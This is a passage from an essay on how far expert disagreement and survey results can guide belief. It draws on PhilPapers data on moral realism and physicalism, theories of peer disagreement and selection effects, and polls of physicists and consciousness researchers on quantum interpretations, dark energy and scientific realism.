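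Many readers will share Helton's suspicion that her first community is dogmatic, but it may seem so only because we can't imagine what would settle its questions. Mathematicians have agreed for more than two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody thinks them dogmatic, because anyone can follow the proof. Helton considers the possibility that our imagination is at fault, and answers that our present methods would then be hopelessly unsuited to philosophy. She finds this unappealing, but it may be true for some questions.

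Philosophers' failure to agree might itself be evidence about morality. Brian Leiter, developing an idea of Nietzsche's, argues that moral philosophers still disagree about fundamental matters after more than two thousand years because there are no objective moral facts for them to find. Singh's main reply, in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (2020), is that the argument undermines itself. Philosophers also disagree about metaethics, so by the same reasoning there would be no fact about whether any metaethical theory, including anti-realism, is true. Singh adds David Brink's example of astronomers, who once disagreed deeply about whether black holes existed without anyone concluding that there was no fact of the matter.

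This reply doesn't answer a more modest version of Leiter's argument, on which long disagreement may just be more likely if there are no moral facts than if there are some that people can discover. But philosophers have disagreed about the mind for just as long, and a patient who may be in agony under a paralysing drug has good reason to think there is a fact about whether she is in agony. If philosophers disagree this persistently even where there are facts, their disagreement about morality is weak evidence that there are no moral facts.

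### Disagreeing with people as good as oneself

Philosophers who learn how their colleagues voted have already studied the arguments themselves, so they must also ask whether the vote should change their own view. In David Christensen's example, friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43 and another gets $45, and the two have been equally good at such sums in the past. Philosophers call such people peers, meaning that they are about equally competent and well informed on the question.

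On the equal-weight view, each friend should now think she is as likely as the other to have made the mistake. On the steadfast view, a friend who did the sum correctly may keep believing her answer, because the figures on the bill still support it. But the friend who got it wrong will think this advice applies to her too. In the restaurant case, most people find the equal-weight view more sensible, and the friends can soon find out who was right by using a calculator.

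The equal-weight view is harder to apply to moral realism. No calculator can settle the dispute, and neither side has a track record that would show the two to be equally reliable. A realist and an anti-realist probably also disagree about how much evidence intuitions provide and whether science can study everything. Adam Elga, a leading defender of the view, allows that people who disagree about many related questions need not regard each other as peers. That makes the view easier to accept, but it lets a philosopher discount her critics because they disagree with her. Many able philosophers also reject the equal-weight view, so by its own standard its supporters should apparently become less confident of it.

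Even a supporter of the equal-weight view can't count hundreds of survey respondents as hundreds of independent peers. If two friends got $45 by copying a third, their agreement is no extra evidence that $45 is right. Giving every respondent equal weight would be the same mistake as applying Condorcet's theorem without allowing for correlation.

Disagreement moderately affects scientists' confidence. Dellsén and colleagues report that when astrophysicists were asked whether disagreement sometimes made them less confident of their own opinions about astrophysics, their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

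The case for giving up a view is stronger when nearly all specialists reject it. In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Bryan Frances discusses views that specialists reject by about four to one or more. He compares a philosopher who holds such a view to a dietician who believes that chocolate causes schizophrenia and then learns that 71 per cent of dieticians disagree and 18 per cent agree. Unless she has some special reason to discount their opinions, it would be unreasonable for her to keep her belief unchanged.

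Frances thinks that philosophers in this position usually ignore the problem or invent an explanation. They may decide that they have evidence the others lack or have misjudged, that the best specialists agree with them, that the others don't really disagree, that some bias has distorted the field, or that they are better judges. Any of these could be true, but a philosopher who admits that she is no more gifted than her colleagues needs evidence for the explanation she chooses.

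He allows that we may sometimes dismiss an argument without finding its mistake. A clever "proof" that 1 + 2 + 3 + ... adds up to −1/12 shouldn't worry someone who can't say what is wrong with it. But a belief in panpsychism isn't nearly as secure as a belief about adding positive numbers.

Frances's argument applies to fewer views than one might expect. In 2009, compatibilists outnumbered philosophers who deny free will by nearly five to one. But in 2020, moral realists outnumbered anti-realists by only about 2.4 to one, and physicalists outnumbered non-physicalists by about 1.6 to one, so neither anti-realists nor non-physicalists are in the dietician's position. Panpsychists and error theorists may be, since 8 and 5 per cent of respondents, respectively, favoured their views, although these figures include many non-specialists.

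### What outsiders can take on trust

Few people would think it odd to take an expert's word for the atomic number of gold, but it seems much odder to take a moral philosopher's word on whether it is right to steal from the rich to give to the poor. In his draft paper *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross considers why. Some philosophers think that people ought to work out such questions for themselves. A simpler explanation is that another philosopher might well have given the opposite answer.

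Ross accepts that even philosophers shouldn't just defer to a colleague on a big question, but he thinks they can rely on one another for smaller ones if they share enough assumptions. For example, philosophers who agree that we should promote everyone's welfare impartially can trust a colleague's results about how to measure welfare. This helps explain why philosophers publish thousands of specialised articles, most of which hardly anyone could check. But someone who doubts the shared assumptions can't rely on the results in the same way. Ross also concedes that any given philosopher is rather unlikely to hold the correct view on a big question.

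In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) proposes another way to divide the labour between philosophers and the public. A strong moral expert would know which moral theory is correct and what follows from it. Even if some philosophers are strong experts, the rest of us have no reliable way to identify them. Also, a person who gives up meat only because a philosopher told her to may not deserve full moral credit for it. A weak moral expert knows which theories are serious candidates and can work out what each implies, without knowing which is correct. Philosophers are trained to do this, and members of the public can then decide which implications to accept.

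This kind of trust has an advantage over trusting the majority, because philosophers who disagree about a conclusion often agree about which premises would lead to it. Mintz-Woo is discussing moral theories, but the same distinction applies in philosophy of mind. Chalmers and his physicalist critics agree that if a zombie world is possible, physicalism is false. Someone who has never studied the argument can reasonably accept that conditional because they agree on it, but she can't learn from their votes whether a zombie world is possible.

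## Who becomes a specialist, and how they read the question

Of the 630 philosophers in leading departments who answered the 2020 survey's question about moral realism, only 94 specialised in metaethics. Specialists have read more of the arguments, so perhaps an outsider should ignore the overall majority and look at what specialists think. But specialists also chose their subject, and what they already believed may have influenced that choice.

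### What specialists answered

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, by LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger, collects specialists' answers from the departments that Bourget and Chalmers selected for comparison with the 2009 survey.

| View | All respondents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 13% of 645 | Philosophy of religion: 74% of 27 |
| Moral realism | 62% of 630 | Metaethics: 68% of 94 |
| Physicalism | 59% of 630 | Philosophy of mind: 60% of 135 |
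| Physicalism | 59% of 630 | Philosophy of cognitive science: 78% of 73 |

If we treat the 94 metaethicists as a random sample of such specialists, the share who are realists has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so metaethicists may be no more realist than their colleagues. Philosophers of mind are almost exactly as physicalist as other philosophers. The margin for the 27 philosophers of religion is about 17 points, but they differ from other philosophers by 61 points.

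Philosophers of mind and philosophers of cognitive science both study the mind, and some people belong to both groups. Yet physicalists outnumber non-physicalists by 2.3 to one among philosophers of mind and by 6.5 to one among philosophers of cognitive science. The second ratio is well above the four to one at which Frances thinks it becomes hard to keep disagreeing with specialists. So someone who decides to trust the specialists on consciousness still has to decide which specialists to trust. Sixty-two per cent of philosophers of mind say there is a hard problem of consciousness, while philosophers of cognitive science are almost evenly divided on the question.

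### A lower figure from 2009

In 2010, Toby Ord commented on the LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that most philosophers were moral realists. Another commenter replied that realism's lead was much smaller among metaethicists, at 42.5 per cent to 38.2 per cent. Ord said this didn't change his point much, because he would have wanted about 80 per cent of specialists to be anti-realists before he thought a non-expert could be so confident in anti-realism.

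The commenter's figures don't fit the published tables. *What Philosophers Believe*, Bourget and Chalmers's paper on the 2009 survey, lists the answers on which specialists and other philosophers differed by more than 9.3 percentage points, counting only people who chose a side. If the commenter's figures included people who lean each way, realists would make up about 53 per cent of the metaethicists who chose a side, compared with 69 per cent of other philosophers. That 16-point gap should put moral realism on the list, but it isn't there. The survey also included 102 metaethicists, and no whole number of them makes 42.5 per cent.

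The commenter may have left out people who lean towards realism, though the tables don't confirm this. Leaving them out would make a big difference, since more than two fifths of the realists in that survey only leaned towards the view. In any case, 68 per cent of metaethicists in 2020 favoured realism and 22 per cent were against it, so there is little reason to think that specialists are less realist than other philosophers.

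### How selection can produce a majority

Suppose that 1,000 students take a philosophy course and half of them are moral realists. Later, 20 of the 500 realists become metaethicists, and so do 10 of the 500 anti-realists. Two thirds of the new specialists are then realists, although nobody has changed their mind. In general:

odds among specialists = odds among students × (realists' rate of entry / anti-realists' rate of entry)

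Persuasion could produce the same result. If 15 realists and 15 anti-realists enter the field, and the arguments they study convert five of the anti-realists, the specialists again divide 20 to 10. A survey taken afterwards can't show which process produced the split.

We can calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain the real figures by itself. About 84 of the 645 respondents in leading departments were theists, and about 20 of those, or roughly one in four, specialised in philosophy of religion. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in 80. This very large difference is believable, because few people want to spend a career on arguments about something they think doesn't exist. Much weaker selection could explain the whole gap between metaethicists and other philosophers, since realists would need to be only about 1.35 times as likely as anti-realists to enter the field.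 In philosophy of cognitive science, physicalists would need to be about three times as likely as non-physicalists to enter.

Selection may also work differently in metaethics, since an error theorist can have a good career arguing that moral claims are false. Although atheists can likewise specialise in arguments against God, few seem to want to.

An online essay, *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts on God, because a leading philosopher of language may have barely studied the arguments. It accepts that believers are more likely to enter the field, but responds that selection also affects the profession as a whole. If undergraduates find philosophy hostile to religion, religious students will tend to leave, and those who stay will teach the next generation. This is a reasonable objection to treating the atheist majority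 among philosophers as a verdict on the arguments, but it doesn't make the theist majority among specialists more reliable, since that may also result from selection.

A post on PhilPapers' discussion forum in December 2009 gave three possible reasons why specialists differ from others. They may judge better, they may have entered the field with different views, or an "insider literature" may have corrupted their judgement. So even if study did change specialists' minds, that wouldn't show that they had moved towards the truth, since students of astrology presumably also become more confident in it as they learn more.

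### Following people through their training

To separate selection from learning, researchers would need to ask students what they believe before their first philosophy course, then ask them again as they choose a speciality, finish their training and look for jobs. They would have to keep asking those who give up philosophy. Otherwise, if the anti-realists all left, the students would seem to have become realists. An even better test would be possible if a university used a lottery to fill a popular seminar on metaethics, because researchers could compare the students who got places with those who didn't.

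The existing comparisons fall well short of this. PhilPeople's survey site compares the 2009 and 2020 answers of people who took both surveys. One version gives 100 points for accepting a view and 75 for leaning towards it, so it can show whether people became surer. But these people were already working in philosophy departments in 2009, and most had presumably chosen their specialities long before. Another forum post noted that the majority for moral realism was smaller among graduate students than among faculty. That may be because students become realists as they learn more, because realists are more likely to get jobs, or because the two generations differ.

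Researchers can also ask specialists about their own histories. For *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion about their beliefs and their work. She notes that some may want to make academic philosophy less secular, and others to make it secular again. Either aim gives people a reason to enter the field regardless of how good its arguments are. Surveys like hers can show what kinds of influence exist, but they leave out students who chose another subject, and people don't always know why they came to believe something.

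Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a University of Warsaw study that compared philosophy students with cognitive science students. The researchers tested whether training changes people's judgements about cases, and took their results as evidence that it gives philosophers no special skill. They acknowledged that their control group wasn't ideal. The cognitive science students took a short introduction to philosophy in their second semester, and courses on language and mind in their third, where they discussed the Gödel story. If both groups had some of the relevant training, we can't learn much about its effects from a small difference between them.

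Rini points out another difficulty with such tests in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Professional philosophers have probably seen the standard cases before, so they may be reporting a view they settled on years ago, while other people are judging the cases for the first time. A good test of training would use new cases. It would also need a way to tell which answers are right, and nobody has one for the most disputed cases.

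If training leaves judgements about cases unchanged, selection becomes a better explanation of why philosophers and the public disagree about which cases involve knowledge. But a student could keep judging every case as before and still become a physicalist because of the causal argument.

### Personality

William James thought that temperament shaped a philosopher's views more than argument did. He divided philosophers into the tough-minded, who tend towards empiricism, and the tender-minded, who tend towards rationalism. Andow (2022), in *How do philosophers and nonphilosophers think about philosophy?*, traces attempts to test such ideas back to 1944, when Hans Eysenck and a colleague recruited people through an advertisement in the journal *Philosophy*. They found that idealists, who think reality is fundamentally mental, did not differ from materialists in shyness, nervousness or several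 other traits. Andow warns that this result may be worthless, since Eysenck probably fabricated data in some of his research.

David Yaden and Derek Anderson carried out a more useful study. According to Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, they asked 314 people, including 264 philosophy professors, questions based on the PhilPapers Survey and measured their personality, well-being, mental health and skill with numbers. Andow quotes their finding of "limited to no support" for the idea that personality or demographics predict philosophical views. In a sample of 314, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.11, so the study would probably have detected a strong influence but might have missed a weak one. Extraversion, for example, does seem to affect philosophers' judgements about free will.

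In his own study, Andow tested whether personality is linked to views about philosophy itself. He found no important link with attitudes to intuition, and only limited evidence of one with opinions about which branches of philosophy are central.

A link with a psychological trait would not necessarily discredit a philosophical view. Byrd's *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* examines how philosophers' views are related to training, personality and performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people say that the ball costs ten cents when it costs five. A view's popularity among people who avoid such mistakes might be slight evidence for it, while its popularity among shy people would probably be irrelevant. In either case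 the influence could run the other way, since years of defending a view may change how a person thinks.

### Trusting people who get other questions right

If selection has distorted a field, one remedy is to give more weight to members who have shown good judgement elsewhere. The commenter who quoted the 2009 figures proposed using atheism as the test, because he thought it was a sign of intelligence and scientific thinking. He offered to bet at three to one that anti-realists would outnumber realists among metaethicists who fully accepted atheism. These were 70 per cent of metaethicists at the time.

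He would probably have lost such a bet in 2020. About 64 of the 94 metaethicists in leading departments were realists and 21 were anti-realists. If 70 per cent again fully accepted atheism, 28 people did not. Even if all 28 were realists, excluding them would leave 36 realists and 21 anti-realists. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 59 per cent of atheist philosophers in the 2020 survey are moral realists, only slightly fewer than the 62 per cent of all respondents.

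The method has a more general weakness, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose half the members of a field are careful thinkers, who get the test question right 90 per cent of the time and the question we care about right 70 per cent of the time. The rest get them right 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Careful thinkers then make up 60 per cent of those who pass the test, and the people who pass are right about our question 62 per cent of the time:

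0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 per cent

Without the test, the figure would be 60 per cent. So even when everyone knows the answer to the test question, and getting it right is a sign of good judgement, one question may add very little information. Several questions would help more, as long as they didn't all depend on the same assumption.

Bensinger ranks fields by their members' views on God and time. A-theorists about time believe there is an objective present, the same for everyone, and B-theorists deny this. According to special relativity, observers moving past each other will disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and no experiment can show that one of them is right. Bensinger therefore treats belief in an objective present as a sign of poor scientific thinking. A field's score is its percentage of theists plus its percentage of A-theorists, minus its percentage of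 B-theorists, and a lower score is meant to be better.

Philosophy of religion has the worst score, 92, followed by medieval and Renaissance philosophy at 71. Philosophy of physical science has the best, −42, followed by philosophy of biology and decision theory, both at −36. Some of these scores depend on very few people. For example, only 16 decision theorists answered the question about time, so one person's answer could change the result by several points.

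Another commenter objected that philosophers who defend an objective present know about relativity and have published answers to the argument from it. Bensinger had not read those papers, though their authors had read the arguments he relied on. He replied that theologians also write learned books against evolution, and that nobody needs to read them all before rejecting their conclusion. He also asked how anyone could have evidence for an objective present, since if it has no effect on people's brains, they would believe in it whether or not it existed.

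The survey supports the objection to some extent. About 3 of the 26 philosophers of physical science who answered were A-theorists, and they almost certainly know about relativity. Most of the group, 62 per cent, were B-theorists, which is some evidence that knowing physics well tends to count against belief in an objective present. But relativity doesn't strictly refute an objective present. One way of observing the universe could be the correct one even if no experiment could identify it, and Bensinger accepts that some versions of the A-theory may be compatible with relativity. His complaint is that A-theorists believe in something they have no evidence for.

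That makes philosophers' views about time a poor test of who is right about consciousness or morality. A-theorists add something to physics that experiments can't detect, and epiphenomenalists and non-naturalist moral realists do much the same. Anyone who marks philosophers down for A-theory will tend to select people who also reject the other two views. The selected group may then agree because its members share a rule about what to believe, and that rule is part of what the wider profession disputes. The question about God has a similar problem, since theists are much less likely to be physicalists.

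The ranking also gives odd results by its own standards. Philosophy of mind and philosophy of cognitive science both score −8, so the ranking gives no reason to trust specialists in one over the other on physicalism, where the two groups differ by 18 points. Decision theorists have one of the best scores, yet Bensinger thinks they are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in their own subject about whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them. He finds this surprising, but it may just mean that being right about time has little to do with being right about Newcomb's problem.

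Ord had made a related point in 2010. He agreed that people can be confident in atheism although fewer than 80 per cent of philosophers accept it, but he thought it "far too convenient" to treat any other disputed view the same way. A fairer test would use questions that have known answers and that neither side has a stake in, such as puzzles in probability or arguments with a hidden mistake. This might identify careful philosophers, though it couldn't show that they are reliable about moral realism.

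### What they meant by "moral realism"

Lance Bush, who studies how people understand questions about metaethics, took the number of moral realists as a sign that something is wrong with academic philosophy. Bensinger disagreed, because he thinks people mean such different things by "moral realism" that the term is mostly useless. He compared morality to baseball. People invented the rules, so in one sense the rules depend on us, but a player who has struck out is still out even if he disagrees. A philosopher who thinks morality is like this might call herself a realist or an anti-realist. Bensinger's own view is close to Jackson's, and he says it could be called either.

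Bush replied that perhaps nobody is more alert than he is to how people misread such questions, but he still thinks Bensinger is wrong about philosophers. He expects some variation, but thinks only a very small minority of the self-described realists hold a view as harmless as the one about baseball.

The survey's question about more specific theories of morality provides some evidence of how respondents used "realism". If they all used it to mean the robust view, the share of realists in each field should be close to the combined share of naturalist realists and non-naturalists.

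| Group in leading departments | Moral realism | Naturalist realism plus non-naturalism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 62% | 58% | 19% |
| Metaethicists | 68% | 66% | 18% |
| Normative ethicists | 74% | 70% | 21% |
| Applied ethicists | 67% | 55% | 38% |

The figures match closely for metaethicists, as Bush would expect. For applied ethicists they differ by 12 points, and constructivism is unusually popular, so some applied ethicists probably count it as a kind of realism. But only 40 applied ethicists answered the more specific question, compared with 64 for the general one, and respondents could choose more than one theory. The comparison also uses only totals, which could match even if individuals' answers didn't.

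Econlib (2010) pointed to another possible sign of confusion. The correlation between moral realism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, was only 0.57, although the connection looks almost true by definition. Most of the shortfall can be explained without confusion, because realists should be cognitivists but some cognitivists are error theorists, who reject realism. In 2009, 67 per cent of those who chose a side on realism were realists, and 79 per cent of those who chose a side on cognitivism were cognitivists. Even if every realist were a cognitivist, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers could therefore not exceed about 0.72. The remaining difference may reflect different readings of the questions or the way the survey scored people who were undecided.

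Some philosophers said they couldn't tell what the question meant. One respondent, whose answers are public on PhilPapers, called it too unclear and added, "I'm an expressivist. That makes it unclear how to read this question." A modern expressivist may say, as a robust realist does, that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, but she takes the sentence to express her opposition to torture in every such situation.

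In the 2009 survey, specialists rejected the choices they were offered slightly more often than other philosophers did, at 15.4 per cent of the time across all questions compared with 12.2 per cent. When asked whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective, 36.9 per cent of specialists rejected the choice. People who know a subject well may see that a short question combines several issues, so forcing them to choose could make their answers less informative.

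Bensinger would prefer to ask how much people would agree about right and wrong if they were all ideally rational and informed. Bush objects that this changes the subject. An anti-realist could expect nearly everyone to agree because humans have similar desires, while a realist could think that even ideal reasoners might miss some moral truths. Bush is right about that, but the answers would still help anyone assess Mackie's argument from disagreement. To find out what philosophers mean by "moral realism", researchers could ask them to explain their answers, as Bush and Moss did with members of the public.

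We can't yet say exactly how many philosophers are realists in the robust sense. Non-naturalists almost certainly are, and they make up 25 per cent of respondents in leading departments. Another 33 per cent chose naturalist realism, which covers Boyd's view and, by his own description, Jackson's. Some of them may think moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, while others may think something closer to what Bensinger says about baseball.

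## Polls of scientists on questions that experiments have not settled

Scientists sometimes disagree for decades about questions that most of them regard as being about the world. Polls show how divided they are on some of these questions, and occasionally whether opinion changed when new evidence arrived. These polls are relevant to philosophy because some people doubt that questions about consciousness and morality are about the world, since philosophers have disagreed about them for so long. They think evidence would otherwise have settled these questions by now.

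### What quantum mechanics describes

Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments very accurately. Physicists use a mathematical expression, the wavefunction, to calculate how likely they are to find an electron in each place. The wavefunction spreads over many places, yet a measurement always finds the electron in one. Physicists agree about the calculations but not about what the electron is doing before they measure it.

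In 2025 the journal Nature emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and invited people at a meeting for the theory's centenary to take part. More than 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, gives the interpretations they favoured.

| Interpretation | Rough idea | Share |
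|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | An electron has no definite position until someone measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wavefunction describes only what people know or should expect | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Pilot wave | An electron always has a definite position, and a wave guides it | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The spread-out wavefunction shrinks to one place by itself from time to time | 4% |
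| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances. By comparison, more than half of the moral realists in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey accepted realism outright, though accepting a view may be less demanding than calling it correct.

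As with "moral realism", people who chose the same label didn't always mean the same thing. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29 per cent said that the wavefunction represents something real, while 63 per cent said that it only gives information about possible measurements. Almost half of the experimental physicists favoured the interpretation, compared with only 20 per cent of respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics. Studying the foundations may put people off the Copenhagen interpretation, or people who already dislike it may be keener to study them.

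The interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly predict the same results. Spontaneous collapse theories are an exception, because they change the equation that governs the wavefunction. Of the respondents, 58 per cent thought experiments would help to decide between the viable approaches. In 2025 some physicists argued that measurements of particles passing through barriers contradicted the pilot wave theory. This would be surprising, since David Bohm built that theory to match the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics.

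Experiments have already ruled out one answer that once seemed beyond their reach. Einstein thought that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. In the 1960s John Bell found a way to test this idea when it is combined with the assumption that distant events can't instantly affect one another. In a later version of his test, two particles fly apart to separate laboratories. An experimenter in one laboratory chooses between two measurements, with results *a* or *a′*, and an experimenter in the other chooses between two more, with results *b* or *b′*. Each result is +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry all four results with them, and that the experimenters' choices neither affect these results nor depend on them. Then for every pair of particles:

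*a*(*b* + *b′*) + *a′*(*b* − *b′*) = 2 or −2

This is because one bracket is always 0 and the other is always 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to about 2.83 for suitably prepared particles, and experimenters have repeatedly found averages above 2. Bohm's theory is consistent with these results because it allows a measurement in one laboratory to affect the particle in the other instantly.

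Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel Prize in 2022 for such experiments. At the centenary meeting, Zeilinger said, "There is no quantum world," and Aspect replied that he disagreed. Both know the evidence as well as anyone, but it rules out neither view.

Physicists show little sign of converging on one interpretation. In a 2016 survey of 149 physicists, only about 7 per cent chose epistemic interpretations, compared with 17 per cent in Nature's poll, but the two polls used different categories and methods. If the increase is real, it may be due more to quantum computing, which encourages physicists to think in terms of information, than to any experimental result. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that opinions in Nature's poll were diverse at every career stage.

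### Opinion about dark energy before and after new data

Physicists use the name dark energy for whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. The simplest theory is that its density never changes, and the main alternative is that it does. These theories are empirically distinguishable. In a simple model, the density of dark energy is proportional to

*s*^(−3(1 + *w*))

where *s* is the size of the universe relative to today and *w* is a number that depends on the kind of dark energy. If *w* is −1, the density is constant. If *w* is −0.9, the density falls by about 19 per cent each time the universe doubles in size. The universe would then have expanded at different rates in the past, which astronomers can check by mapping galaxies at different distances.

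Two polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after new data on dark energy. In the summer of 2024, 85 scientists at a conference on black holes in Copenhagen answered a questionnaire. In March 2025, the team running DESI, an instrument that maps millions of galaxies, released data that strengthened earlier hints that dark energy is changing. A few months later, for *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to 1,675 readers of Physics Magazine and members of the American Physical Society.

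| View | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy is constant | 38% | 24.0% |
| Dark energy varies over time | 16% | 25.9% |
| "Big bang" means only that the universe was once hot and dense | 68% | 68.4% |
| Black holes preserve information | 53% | 54.2% |
| String theory is the best candidate for quantum gravity | 21% | 18.9% |
| Matter that falls into a black hole ends in a singularity | 29% | 40.5% |

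Opinion about dark energy differed between the polls in the direction of the new data, by slightly more than chance would usually produce. The answers about the big bang, information and string theory, where no comparable evidence had arrived, hardly differed. But one poll asked black hole specialists and the other asked a magazine's readers, and their answers about singularities differed by nearly 12 points without any new discovery to explain it. Support for the Copenhagen interpretation also differed, at 35.7 per cent in 2025 and 28 per cent in the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025). Afshordi and colleagues therefore call the DESI data only a possible cause of the change. One respondent mentioned the data as a reason for not choosing either theory.

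The discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up is a clearer case. Until 1998 most cosmologists expected gravity to be slowing the expansion. Two teams then found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so further away, than they would be if the expansion were slowing. Within a few years nearly all cosmologists accepted that it was speeding up.

### What consciousness researchers think

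Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, report the views of 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019. Respondents judged how promising ten theories were. More than half found global workspace theory promising, and more than half said the same of higher-order theories and of predictive processing theories. Higher-order theories say that a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Predictive processing theories treat perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its input. Most varieties of predictive processing weren't yet primarily theories of consciousness, and researchers had tested them less than the older theories, which may have helped their popularity.

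Experiments could distinguish between some of these theories. The brain activity that goes with consciousness should come relatively late after a picture appears if workspace or higher-order theories are right, and earlier if integrated information theory is right. But Francken and colleagues warn that researchers who mean different things by "consciousness" may be studying different things. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought that people can have experiences beyond what they can think about or report. Someone who thinks so may look for consciousness at the back of the brain, while someone who defines consciousness by access may look at the front, and both may find what they are looking for. In *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, who are associated with several rival theories, acknowledge an intense debate about whether their theories concern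 the same phenomenon.

Respondents were also divided on questions closer to physicalism. About 67 per cent thought that a full account of functions and behaviour would leave out something about consciousness, and about the same share thought that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness was possible. At least a third must have held both views, which means that many who thought such an account would leave something out still thought science could explain consciousness. Seventy-two per cent thought that consciousness evolved because it is useful, which epiphenomenalists deny.

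For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked 247 people at two conferences in 2025 which theories they found most promising. Francken and colleagues had surveyed one of these conferences, an annual one, so Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers could compare its attendees' answers with those from the earlier survey.

| Theory | 2018–19 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
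| Global workspace | 55% | 46% |
| Predictive processing | 58% | 32% |
| Integrated information | 43% | 26% |
| Higher-order | 51% | 23% |
| Recurrent processing (feedback within sensory areas is enough) | 35% | 19% |

Support may have fallen generally because the format changed: people rated every theory in the earlier survey but ticked only the most promising ones in the later one. Workspace theory kept more of its support than the others in the table, even though the adversarial test published a few months earlier had gone against one of its main predictions. There is no sign that the result turned researchers against the theory. They may have thought its defenders had explained the failure well enough, or that the test was too indirect to matter much.

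Opinion about animals changed more clearly. The share of this conference's respondents who attributed consciousness to fish rose from 60 to 76 per cent, and the share for worms from 26 to 46 per cent. Philosophers' answers moved the same way between the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and 2025. Nobody asked respondents for their reasons. New studies of animal behaviour or a change in attitudes to animals may have persuaded people, and the later respondents were also a different group.

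### Whether electrons are real

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true and that the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Instrumentalists regard such theories as tools for predicting what we can observe. In 2021 Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber, in *Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism*, asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements from 0, for completely wrong, to 100, for exactly right. The physicists' average ratings included these:

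| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Something in the world behaves like an electron | 87.0 |
| Electrons exist | 85.3 |
| General relativity is a true theory | 70.5 |
| Our most successful physics shows what the world is really like | 64.8 |
| Newtonian mechanics is a true theory | 62.5 |
| Later physicists will largely refute today's best theories | 51.4 |

Henne and colleagues combined 22 of the ratings into a realism score, on which physicists averaged 68.9 and philosophers 64.5. Respondents disagreed more than these averages suggest. A group of 61 physicists with mostly instrumentalist views gave an average rating of 77 to the claim that something behaves like an electron, but 56 to the claim that electrons exist. Some respondents must have used "true" loosely, since Newton's theory is well known to give wrong answers for very fast objects.

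Realists and instrumentalists expect the same readings from every instrument. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, say that no crucial experiment could decide between them. Evidence can still bear on a premise of their arguments. For example, instrumentalists often argue that because physicists have abandoned many successful theories, they will probably abandon current ones too. Historians can check how often this has happened and how much of the old theories survived.

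An earlier poll by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén, published in 2020, also found physicists more realist than scholars who study science. The two polls used different statements, so comparing them can't show whether opinion has changed. Evidence has changed scientists' minds about particular things they can't observe. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald doubted for years that atoms existed, then announced in 1909 that new experiments had convinced him. The experiments didn't settle the general dispute, because an instrumentalist can say that atoms had become an even more useful idea. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that physicists who manipulate electrons in the laboratory would believe in them more firmly. Henne and colleagues found no difference in overall realism between experimental and theoretical physicists, though physicists with longer careers were slightly more realist.

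Pizzochero and Dellaferrera tested whether a language model could reproduce these opinions. They prompted GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to imitate each of the 535 respondents, giving it a physicist's field and experience or a philosopher's stated position. The model's average ratings differed from the human averages by about 8 points for physicists and 9 for philosophers. Its answers were much less varied than people's and slightly less realist. Two later models came about as close as GPT-3.5 to the physicists' averages.

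This result is useful for predicting surveys, but it doesn't add 535 opinions to the original 535. The philosophers' positions were already in the prompts, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera note that such models mainly reflect the views in their training text. One model also produced all the imitations, so they are far from independent, and any mistake in what it learned about physicists could affect them all. The imitations don't offer new arguments either. If a model examined the arguments itself and found a new one, people could assess it on its merits.

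### What a change of opinion reveals

Scientists may disagree because the evidence hasn't arrived, as with dark energy, or because their theories predict the same observations, as many interpretations of quantum mechanics do. They may also mean different things by a word. Disagreement is common in all three cases, so we can infer little about its cause from the disagreement alone. Physicists and philosophers also divide similarly on some questions. For example, 26 per cent of respondents to the Big Mysteries Survey and 32 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey said it is a brute fact, needing no explanation, that the constants of nature have values that permit life.

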